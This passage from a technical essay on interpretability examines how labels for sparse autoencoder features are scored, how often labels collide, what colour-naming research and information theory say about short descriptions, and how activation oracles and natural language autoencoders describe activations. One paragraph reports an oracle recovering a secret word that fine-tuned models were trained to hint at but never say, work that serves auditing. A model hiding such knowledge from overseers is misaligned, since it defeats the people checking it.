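where r⁺ is the share of active passages that the label leads a model to accept, and r⁻ is the share of inactive ones that it leads the model to reject. The label "text" would fit every passage, so r⁻ is 0 and so is the score. But "mathematics" would score 1 on the passages in the first row of the table and 0 on those in the second. The formula exposes an empty label, while a merely broad one still depends on who chose the inactive passages.

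### Strong examples and weak ones

The label also depends on which active passages the model sees. Many labelling systems show it only the passages on which the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues compared this with drawing examples from the whole range of activity, using more than 500 features and testing each label on passages from every tenth of the range. Labels based on the strongest examples were more concise and better at rejecting inactive passages, but they missed more of the active ones and did worst where the activity was weak. Testing only on the strongest passages, as many evaluations do, would not have revealed this weakness. Labels based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Using a different collection of text can change the label even more, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in their 2021 experiment on BERT.

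One could take this trade-off as support for the claim about phrases. Some features may be so irregular that a phrase must either fit the strong cases and miss the weak ones, or cover every case and convey very little. Two other results could also support the claim. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model than Llama 70B, didn't score much higher, and that both models' labels scored about as well as a person's. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write labels in a restricted, structured language, and these were as accurate as labels in English, and more concise and consistent. If a better writer or a different language barely changes the score, the limit might lie in short descriptions generally.

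But a test with easy inactive passages would produce the same pattern. If the label "mathematics" already gets a perfect score, a labeller who works out that the feature needs both plural nouns and algebra can't score any higher. So neither result shows whether the limit is in the phrases or in the tests.

### Counterexamples

Two labels can make the same prediction for every passage in a test and still differ in meaning. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in such text the word "wait" often comes just before the model abandons one approach for another. A feature active there might respond to the word or to the change of plan:

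| Passage | "the word 'wait'" | "a change of plan" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait, that's wrong. Let's try x = 3." | active | active |
| "Now add the two sides." | inactive | inactive |
| "Please wait by the entrance" | active | inactive |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | inactive | active |

If every passage in the test resembles the first two, the labels get identical scores, no matter how many passages the test includes. The last two passages, which Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, are enough to distinguish the labels. If the feature is active at the entrance and inactive on the blocked route, it responds to the word.

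A counterexample rules out every label that gives the wrong prediction for it, but more than one label always remains. "The word 'wait'", "'wait' as a verb" and "requests to pause" are all consistent with the result for the sentence about the entrance. We could separate those three with "a long wait" and "hold on a moment", but other candidates would remain. A tester can rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought of, so a label that has survived many well-chosen counterexamples is better supported than one that has survived many random passages.

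Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, applied this idea to features that seemed to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activity on passages with and without reasoning, which doesn't show whether a feature tracks the reasoning or the words that go with it. The team inserted suspected cue words into other text to see whether they were enough to activate the feature, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect features to track the words. Reasoning takes many forms, while the words that accompany it vary little. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty tends to preserve the stable cue and suppress the variation, so a dictionary can end up with a feature for the word "wait" instead of one for reconsidering.

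Wang and colleagues removed the cue words from passages in which the writer backtracks, then tried to detect the backtracking with sparse autoencoders. Two standard autoencoders, which process one token at a time, detected less than 5% of the cases. One trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text detected 66%. The averaged activations therefore held information about backtracking beyond the cue words, and the token-by-token autoencoders mostly missed it. "Backtracking" would be the wrong label for one of their "wait" features, although it is an adequate word for the behavior itself.

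A labelling system can look for counterexamples as it works. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built one that proposes several competing labels, writes prompts designed to tell them apart, checks the feature's activity on each prompt, and revises the labels. On Gemma 2 models and some other networks, it produced better labels than a model that wrote one label from one set of examples. Better phrases therefore existed for at least some of the features labelled by the older method.

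It takes less compute to show the labelling model some inactive passages from the start. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to search large collections of text by properties such as tone or style. They used a dictionary of 65,536 entries for Llama 3.3 70B, most of which already had labels. To relabel an entry, they gave a language model ten active passages and ten random inactive ones and asked for the most specific property that the active ones had and the others lacked. They also told the model to look at the words before the marked tokens, since a feature may depend on those words.

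The search matches a user's query to feature labels, then ranks documents by how active the matching features are. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a standard search by meaning returned a document about loops. The feature search used a dictionary feature labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop" and returned a text that kept repeating the French phrase "de la peur et". When Jiang and colleagues relabelled the whole dictionary using general text and chat logs, searches improved on collections similar to those sources.

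It is unclear how much of the gain came from the inactive passages. The relabelling also changed the text that supplied the examples, and the gains appeared where that text resembled the documents being searched. Ten random passages are also weak counterexamples, for the same reason that twenty were in the test of "mathematics". To sharpen that label to "plural nouns in algebra", the model would need inactive passages from geometry and inactive examples of singular nouns from algebra.

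### What the feature does to the output

Some pairs of labels fit exactly the same possible passages. A feature active on the numeral 7 might represent the number of days in a week or the fourth prime number. These are the same number, so no text can contain one without the other. But the labels suggest different effects on the output. The active feature might make the network more likely to write "days" if the first label is right, or "prime" if the second is. A tester therefore has to change the feature and look at the output to choose between them.

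High scores on activating text don't determine the result of that test. McCann credits *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) with showing this for neurons.

Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the passages that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation. Its activating passages have no simple pattern, because they are places where such a word is likely to come next, and a label based on them scored only 0.6 on detection. A researcher who looked only at activity might conclude that no short phrase fits the feature, but "promotes words about reputation" describes its effect well. Across the features they tested in that layer, those with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average.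 Researchers should therefore check whether a badly labelled feature's effect is easier to describe before counting it as evidence for the claim about phrases.

Liu and Deng tried to find out from the weights alone where in a network each kind of label works. A language model has an input table, with a list of numbers for each token it can read, and an output table, with a list for each token it can write. The dot product of a feature's encoder direction with an entry in the input table indicates how strongly that token tends to activate the feature. The dot product of its decoder direction with an entry in the output table indicates how much the feature raises that token's score. If the ten tokens with the largest dot products in either table are variants of one idea, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "chilled", the feature has an obvious label on that side.

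In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features had a coherent group of input tokens and almost none had a coherent group of output tokens. The share with coherent inputs fell quickly and was negligible after the first third of the network, while the share with coherent outputs rose to more than half by the last layer. A labeller who considers only the input will therefore do well in this network's early layers and badly in its late ones. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same table for input and output, both shares were high near the start and end of the network and low in the middle.

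These shares depend on the chosen thresholds. Liu and Deng set their three thresholds at the median values in a single layer, then applied them to the other layers. The pattern across layers changed little when they moved the thresholds, and a language model that judged the same groups of tokens mostly agreed with the classification. In their zeroing tests, coherent features typically moved the score of their main output token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features. These tests check only a feature's output, because removing what a feature writes can't show what it reads from the input.

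Many features, especially in the middle layers of the Gemma models, had no coherent group of tokens on the output side. Liu and Deng point out that such a feature may still have a precise effect. It could, for instance, change which earlier words the next layer uses without making any particular word more likely. These features are more likely than the badly labelled ones above to be hard to describe in a short phrase. But a feature with no matching tokens may still be easy to describe, for example as "a sentence that contradicts the one before".

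Testers also need to know whether the feature affects the network's behaviour. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, describes current practice as "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes a statistical test of whether a feature is necessary for a given behaviour. The test compares the network's results with and without the feature, can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and limits the share of false positives when researchers test a whole dictionary. Because the test doesn't use labels, a feature can pass it with any label or none.

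### Scores from random networks

Labels can score well even when the network has not learned meaningful features. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers (the standard design for language models) that still had random weights. McCann reports that automated labels for these untrained networks scored similarly to those for trained transformers.

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. The word "cat" produces a different activation from the word "of", and a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that separates them. The label "the word 'cat'" would then predict very well when the feature is active. Detection and fuzzing measure only how well a label predicts this, so a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything about cats.

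*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with baselines in which part of the autoencoder, rather than the network, was random. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary autoencoders 0.90, and the two were also close on the other measures. Most of the 0.90 score evidently doesn't depend on having learned the right dictionary.

Intervention scores separated trained features from random ones more clearly in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, where features from a trained dictionary scored higher, especially under strong interventions. However, their random dictionary was completely untrained, which makes it easier to outscore than baselines with only some random parts.

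Even real dictionaries are difficult to compare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the labelling and scoring procedure in four ways, using two language models and four kinds of score, including simulation, detection and fuzzing. They found that the scores do not reflect stable properties of the features, because they depend too much on choices in the procedure. If one paper reports 0.80 for its labels and another reports 0.75, the difference may come entirely from the procedure, not from the features or the labels.

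Random controls give us less reason to trust labels, but they aren't evidence that human language is too coarse to describe a network's features. The labels for an untrained network do well because its features are easy to describe. To support the claim that language is too coarse, a control would need features that matter to the network's behaviour but that careful labellers still can't describe well.

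### Labels from the direction alone

All the labelling methods so far start from examples or from lists of tokens. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead trained a language model to write a label straight from the feature's decoder direction. The model reads a fixed instruction that contains nothing about the feature. Partway through the network, the method adds the direction to the activations for part of that instruction, scaled to a fixed fraction of their usual size. The later layers then produce the label. (Natural language autoencoders also turn the inside of a network into text, but they describe whole activations.)

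Without training for this task, Gemma 3 27B gave the right label, by the standard described below, for 1 to 3% of features. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers after the insertion point on features that already had labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features. Those labels came from activating examples, and a language model first filtered out labels that were vague or didn't fit. With 1,500 training examples, the model's labels agreed with the existing ones for 36% of new features in the broadest test, rising to 52% with 48,000 examples.

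Once the model is trained, the method is quick because it doesn't require running millions of tokens through the network for each new dictionary. The same model labelled features from a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with 64% agreement. A linear map also let it label features from other Gemma models. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this worked slightly better than training that model to label its own features. But agreement was lower in later layers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it fell from 52% in an early layer to 27% in a late one, although the late-layer version had half as many training examples.

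Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two labels doesn't show that either is correct. When the labels differ, either could be wrong, and when they match, both could share a mistake, since the model learned from labels of the same kind. Meng and colleagues hoped to describe what the feature itself represents, not just what its activating passages have in common. A few hand-picked cases are encouraging. One feature was strongest on the word "forever" in all sorts of contexts. The Neuronpedia label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new one was "forever". Another feature was strongest on the word "lively", in passages about debates, music and places. The existing label mentioned energetic social activities, and the new one was "lively atmosphere". The label "the word 'lively'" would fit those passages better than either.

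The model can also combine directions. When Meng and colleagues inserted a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee". When they reversed the direction of a feature labelled "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan", which is related but not an opposite. The label evidently changes with the direction, but none of these cases tested whether the words predict what the feature does. A model trained to label the algebra feature "plural nouns" would learn to write that, even if the direction contains much more.

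## How many features a vocabulary can tell apart

A true label can fit more than one feature. If a dictionary has more features than the labeller has labels, at least two features must share a label. This is the simplest argument that human vocabularies are too small for neural networks, and it doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

### Counting labels

Suppose someone picks one of eight features at random. You can find out which one with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of candidates, so identifying the feature takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The feature's label can replace some of the questions. With only two labels, it is best to assign four features to each, and the label then replaces one question. In general, k labels provide at most log₂ k bits, while identifying one of N features takes log₂ N bits.

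Broden, the list of concepts used in Network Dissection, has 1,197 entries, so choosing one of them gives at most 10.2 bits of information. Picking out one feature in a dictionary of 34 million would require 25.0 bits. If Broden were used to label the whole dictionary, each entry would have to cover about 28,000 features on average. A dictionary of this size is above the range of 100,000 to 10 million features that McCann gives for modern dictionaries.

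If a list has fewer labels than the dictionary has features, and each feature gets only one label, some features must share a label. But this proves very little about the network, because a researcher who doubles the size of the dictionary adds one bit to the information needed to tell its features apart without changing the network.

The count also grows greatly once people can combine words. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10,000³, or a trillion, sequences. That is about 40 bits, or 29,000 sequences for each of the 34 million features. Most of the sequences are nonsense, but if even one in a thousand makes sense, a billion remain, or 30 bits. Broden has 285 million sets of three entries, more than enough if the labeller may join entries as Mu and Andreas did. Counting therefore doesn't support the claim that short phrases are insufficient.

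A vocabulary with many phrases can still fail to tell features apart. The eight main points of the compass can distinguish eight directions, but if eight features respond to different bearings between 0 and 20 degrees, the nearest compass point to every one of them is north. The eight words could carry 3 bits of information, but here they carry none because every feature gets the same label. In the same way, a trillion phrases don't help if the features are crowded into a region that few of the phrases describe. Whether features are crowded like this has to be measured.

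### Descriptive resolution

McCann calls it *descriptive collision* when several distinct features carry the same label, and measures how much the labels still tell us with a quantity called *descriptive resolution*. If n features share a label, a reader who has seen the label still needs log₂ n bits to identify the feature. We average this over all N features and subtract it from the total:

resolution = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

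The sum has one term for each distinct label. Here is the calculation for an invented dictionary of eight features:

| Label | Features (n) | Bits still missing (log₂ n) | Share of dictionary (n/N) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plural nouns | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| algebra | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Arabic text | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| apostrophes | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.25, so the labels resolve 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits, or 58% of the total. Four labels would have resolved 2 bits if each had covered two features. If the labeller then splits the "plural nouns" group into "plural nouns in algebra", "plural nouns in chemistry", "plural nouns in contracts" and "plural nouns in recipes", the resolution rises to 2.75 bits.

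Serial numbers would resolve all 3 bits, because the measure captures only identifying power and not whether the labels are true or useful.

### The 722 labelled features

McCann computed the resolution of the expert labels that include "plural nouns" so many times. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) released these labels with *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of how small groups of dictionary features produce particular behaviours in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

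| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled features | 722 |
| Distinct labels | 235 |
| Features that share a label with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features that share a label with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features with the commonest label, "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Bits needed to identify a feature | 9.50 |
| Bits that the labels resolve | 6.65 (70.0%) |

The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. McCann's average of 3.07 features per label understates how many features typically share a label, because 129 of the 235 labels apply to only one feature each. The sizes of the largest groups imply that a feature picked at random belongs, on average, to a group of more than 20 with the same label.

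If the 235 labels had been spread evenly over the features, they would have resolved 7.88 bits. The limited number of labels therefore accounts for 1.62 of the missing bits. The other 1.23 are missing because some labels, such as "plural nouns", were used more often than others.

McCann treats collisions as inherent in labeling because there are far fewer short labels than features in the dictionaries they describe. The labels in this collection don't support this. They average 2.98 words, which by the earlier count gave the labelers about 40 bits, and they used fewer than 7. A single word from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have been enough to give each of the 722 features its own label. The collisions are therefore evidence of how people choose labels rather than of a shortage of phrases.

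The authors' notes cover 70 features, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". According to one note, a "plural nouns" feature predicts forms like "are" and "were". McCann's figures don't account for the notes, and neither would any system that stores only the label.

### Labels for a diagram of grammar

McCann's paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It reports 470 labelled features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate. That makes 746, but the paper gives a total of 722 and doesn't explain the missing 24. The gap is too small to matter much. Even if all 24 had unique labels, 79.5% of the features would still share a label with another feature. The paper also reports "plural nouns" in 18 layers, but the 18 in its table is a count of combinations of a layer and a component within it.

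A more serious problem is how the features were selected. Marks and colleagues mostly studied subject–verb agreement, the rule behind "the teacher is" but "the teachers are". They gave Pythia-70M pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and estimated how much each dictionary feature affected the choice of verb. They kept the features with large effects and labelled them. In another experiment, they labelled 67 features of a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender.

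A collection made this way is bound to contain many features for singular and plural. Thirteen of its fifteen most common labels are about grammatical number, and they cover 307 of the 722 features. The other two are "she" and "he". The 2024 version of the study covers only Pythia, but the Gemma labels probably have a similar origin. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) mentions 2025 work that used sparse autoencoders to find agreement circuits in both models. McCann, too, attributes Gemma's lower resolution (61.8% of the maximum, compared with 80.9% for Pythia) to Gemma having more labelled features in the same conceptual region.

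The 82.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often features in a random sample would share a label. Marks and colleagues trained 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 entries, or about 620,000 in all (many of them never active). A random sample of 277 would include far fewer features for plural nouns. But anyone who labels a complete dictionary will encounter all the similar features that a random sample leaves out, so the concentration of features around "plural nouns" may be representative of one part of the dictionary.

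The purpose of the labels also matters. Marks and colleagues wrote them on diagrams that showed how the model gets from a subject to a verb, and "plural nouns" is often all that a reader of such a diagram needs to know. Marks and colleagues also raised the threshold for including features in one circuit to keep the labelling manageable, so McCann is wrong to assume that the labellers had unlimited time for each feature.

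Some of the repetition may not be a fault. Each layer has its own dictionary, so if a network detects a plural subject early and passes that information from layer to layer, the same property will appear as a separate dictionary feature in every layer. Marks and colleagues describe something similar, where features for the noun's number become inputs to later features that promote the matching verb. McCann treats features in different layers as distinct by definition, but grants that this kind of repetition may be informative about the model. Adding the layer number to each label would be enough to tell such features apart.

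Passing information forward can't explain all the collisions, though. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two networks, an average of more than five per place. All ten "she" features come from a single place. In both cases, the label doesn't distinguish between features in the same dictionary.

McCann also overstates the resolution by counting two labels as different whenever their wording differs, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels. Merging them would lower the resolution by about 0.09 bits, and there may be other such groups.

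### Scoring a label against similar features

Detection, the test in which a model uses a label to guess which passages activate a feature, can't reveal collisions, because a feature's score depends only on its own label and on where it is active. Suppose every feature in a dictionary has a different label, and somebody replaces all the labels with the first feature's label. The first feature's detection score stays the same, although its label no longer distinguishes it from the others.

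McCann proves a narrower result, that two features with the same label and identical activity must get the same score. Most features that share a label are active on somewhat different text, so their scores may differ. McCann expects those scores to be highly correlated but hasn't tested this. Fuzzing and simulation also judge one feature at a time, so they don't show whether two features share a label either.

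The remedy that McCann proposes, *discrimination scoring*, uses passages from similar features as the counterexamples. It works as follows:

1. Find the features most similar to the one being scored. Similarity here is the overlap score from Network Dissection, with passages in place of pixels.
2. For each similar feature, collect pairs of passages. One passage in each pair activates only the feature being scored, and the other activates only its neighbour.
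3. Show a language model the label and ask how probable it is that each passage activates the feature.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the passage that really activates the feature gets the higher probability, and average this over the neighbours.

Take a feature for plural nouns in algebra and a neighbour for plural nouns in chemistry. One pair might be "the roots of the equation" and "the acids in the flask". With the label "plural nouns", the model has no reason to prefer either, so it should score about 0.5 over many pairs. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should score close to 1. (As written, McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so a model that returned identical probabilities would score 0. Counting a tie as half would fix this.)

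These passages come from particular features in the dictionary, unlike the counterexamples that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi collected, so a low score also shows which neighbouring features the label fails to exclude.

The definition doesn't cover a feature that is active only where another feature is also active. If the neighbour is active on every plural noun, no passage activates the algebra feature alone, so the pairs can't be made. The same problem arises when two features in different layers are active on exactly the same passages, and only a test of their effects could tell them apart.

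McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much work as detection. That estimate seems too high, because 32 pairs need 64 judgements and the detection test that EleutherAI describes already needs 25. McCann published the procedure without any scores, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run it at scale. McCann also has not measured how often machine-written labels collide, but predicts that they do so at least as often as human ones.

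McCann also suggests a correction that takes less computation, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that carry it. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.0094. This would discourage repetition, but a labeller could avoid the penalty by numbering the labels "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on. Discrimination scoring would give such labels no advantage, since a number doesn't help anyone choose between two passages.

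### Colour words

Colour naming shows how people use a few words to name many things. The World Color Survey collected names for 330 colour chips from speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies. Some of these languages have only a handful of common colour terms. Identifying one of 330 equally likely chips takes 8.4 bits, but one term from a vocabulary of six conveys at most 2.6 bits.

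Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, tested whether such vocabularies are nevertheless efficient. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred, so the model represents it as a cloud of probability around one chip. An efficient vocabulary minimises

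F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

Here M is the speaker's blurred idea, W is the word and U is the actual colour. I(M; W) measures the vocabulary's complexity as the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's idea. I(W; U) measures its accuracy as the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. The number β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity.

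A simple example is a world with four equally common colours: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. Speakers never confuse red with blue, but when they think a colour is light red, there is a one in four chance that it is really dark red, and likewise for the other shades.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F when β = 1.03 | F when β = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
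| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −0.03 | −5.00 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 | −5.13 |

The first distinction, between red and blue, uses one bit and adds one bit of accuracy. Naming the shades uses another bit but adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because the speaker isn't sure of the shade. Of these three vocabularies, the one with only "red" and "blue" is best until β reaches about 5.3. As β becomes very large, the best vocabulary has a separate word for every colour.

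Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best possible trade-offs for the 330 chips and compared them with the survey's languages and English. All the languages they evaluated came close to the limit, with an average β of 1.03. Almost any sensible vocabulary might do well on this measure, so they also built 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the colour circle, which kept their arrangement but changed the hues they covered. For 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary gave a better trade-off than every variant.

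The fit isn't perfect. The model predicts that a language with very few terms will have one for yellow, but the languages with the simplest vocabularies have black, white and red instead. Zaslavsky and colleagues also had to use the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, though the result held for languages left out of the estimate. When they assumed that people need every colour equally often, the languages still came close to the limit, but the model predicted their categories less well.

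The same kind of vocabulary can arise without human eyes or brains. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one had to signal to another which colour it was shown. The networks developed vocabularies with trade-offs very similar to those of human languages, and this depended on the use of discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) got more clearly human-like results when networks both used the words to communicate and passed them on to new learners than when they did only one of these.

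A vocabulary can also leave things unnamed. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza people, named on average only about half of the 23 coloured tiles they were shown. The most common response was "don't know", and the average tile received about eight different names across speakers.

People may still be able to distinguish colours that they group under one word. In the model, the speaker has a more precise colour in mind than the word conveys, and the vocabulary stays small because the burden of extra precision outweighs its benefit. Feature labels may be coarse for a similar reason. The label "plural nouns in algebra" adds little to "plural nouns" for someone reading a diagram of subject–verb agreement, though the extra words would help someone searching a dictionary for that one feature. But colour words developed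 over generations of use, while a few researchers wrote the labels in McCann's collection, so there is less reason to think that the labels strike an efficient balance.

### Quantities without gaps

Besides identifying a feature, a label may have to convey an amount, such as how strongly the feature is active. Because amounts vary continuously, no finite set of labels can specify every amount exactly, but information theory gives the best accuracy that a given number of bits allows.

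Suppose one number in an activation varies across inputs with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of variance σ². Someone guesses this number from a message of R bits, and D is the average squared error of the guesses.

1. Before the message arrives, the uncertainty about the number is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits, the standard formula for a Gaussian.
2. Afterwards, what remains is an error whose average square is D. The Gaussian is the most uncertain distribution with a given average square, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πeD).
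3. The message must have supplied at least the difference, ½ log₂(σ²/D), and it can't have supplied more than R bits. Therefore D is at least σ² × 2^(−2R).

The fraction of variance explained is 1 − D/σ², so it can be at most 1 − 2^(−2R). This maximum is 0.75 with one bit and about 0.94 with two. Each extra bit divides the smallest possible squared error by four.

The limit is hard to reach in practice. If the message records only whether the number is above or below its average, the best guesses explain 0.64 of the variance. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018) explain in *Analog-to-Digital Compression* that approaching the limit requires encoding many numbers together.

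Suppose the numbers in a whole activation are independent and have equal variance. It is then best to give each number the same number of bits, because moving a bit from one number to another quadruples the error in the first and removes only three quarters of the error in the second. The limit has the same form as before, with R bits for each number. The following table applies it to an activation of 512 numbers, as in Pythia-70M, and a description written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

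| Bits for each number | Highest fraction of variance explained | Words needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 39 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 78 |

The word counts assume that every sequence of words is a usable message, as in an artificial code. Ordinary English would need more words, because many sequences make no sense. Even in such a code, three words can't come close to specifying an activation. Counting therefore supports the claim about phrases, but only for descriptions of whole activations. A label for a dictionary feature just has to identify one entry, which takes about 25 bits in a dictionary of 34 million.

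Real activations may need fewer bits than the table suggests. For two numbers with variances of 16 and 1, using two bits on the first explains 0.88 of the total variance, compared with 0.75 for one bit on each. Kipnis and colleagues give the general rule, which assigns the most bits to the numbers that vary most and none to those that vary least. Structure in the activations can save even more bits. Suppose the toy network with arrows for French, dogs and contracts only received texts with exactly one of the three features, at strength 1. Naming the feature would then take 1.6 bits and recover the activation perfectly.

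The limit applies equally to a human language, a computer file and any code a machine might invent, so long as each is restricted to R bits. It does not depend on whether people have the right concepts. Someone who understands "French, strength 1.9" needs only another digit, not a new concept, to understand "French, strength 1.87".

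## Describing an activation in whole sentences

A labeller names a dictionary feature once, and readers see the same few words wherever the feature is active. Some newer methods instead have a language model write a new description for each activation, sometimes a few hundred words long. These descriptions are a harder test of human language than labels are, because the model can choose any words and has room to qualify them. However, it is hard to tell how much of an activation a description captures and whether the description is true.

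### Questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by giving further training to copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains the number of a layer, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Early in the oracle's processing, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

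h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. The oracle's remaining layers process the result like any other token and produce an answer.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions are about the instructions the other model was following, such as the tone it had to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. For the rest, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens from just before or after those the activations came from.

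Karvonen and colleagues then tried very different questions. Other researchers had trained copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle had never received activations from such a model, and the word did not appear in the text. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the network's internals. Across four tasks of this general kind, the best oracles matched or beat every other method on three.

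An oracle is trained only on questions that researchers can already answer, and a question can suggest its own answer. These are two reasons to want a description of an activation that doesn't depend on a question.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model to write such descriptions without known correct ones to learn from. The method scores a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the method to four of the company's Claude models.

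A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The *verbaliser* gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one token in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.
- The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

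If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average over many activations and descriptions of

‖h − R(z)‖²

A sparse autoencoder minimises the same squared distance. A natural language autoencoder needs no sparsity penalty because all the information about an activation has to pass through a text of fewer than 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

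The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which small changes to its weights bring its guesses closer to the original activations. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it outputs words, and there is nothing halfway between "rabbit" and "mouse", so it learns by trial and error. In the versions for publicly available models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

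The loss does not favour readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled strings while the reconstructions got better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. The first is a *warm start* for both parts before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to "think about" where each snippet stops. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

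During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start. For each word that it writes, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

Σ p(w) log₂ (p(w)/q(w))

Here q(w) is the probability that the verbaliser gave to the word w just after the warm start, and p(w) is the probability it gives now. Suppose it originally chose between "text" and "story" with equal probability. If it now chooses "text" nine times out of ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it now always writes a string that used to have a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is about 10 bits. The penalty is therefore much larger for a private code made of odd strings than for a change of emphasis.

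The penalty can't stop familiar words from taking on private meanings, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the sentences mean in ordinary language.

### What the recovered variance measures

The fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if every guess were the average activation. The typical distance between the rebuilt activation and the original is therefore still √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between the average and the original.

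The missing 0.3 has several more ordinary explanations than a limit on what English can express. A text of limited length leaves some error in any code, as the calculation in bits showed. Training also stopped while each doubling of the number of steps was still adding roughly the same amount to the score. And even when the right words exist, the verbaliser may fail to write them or the reconstructor may misread them.

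The measure also scores a description by how much variance it explains, which is not the same as how important it is. Suppose activations differ in only two independent ways. The topic of the text accounts for 90% of the variance, and whether the speaker is lying accounts for 10%. The description "a conversation about tax" scores 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is easy to express by adding "and the speaker is lying". An auditor would much rather have a description that mentions only the lie, but that description scores 0.1.

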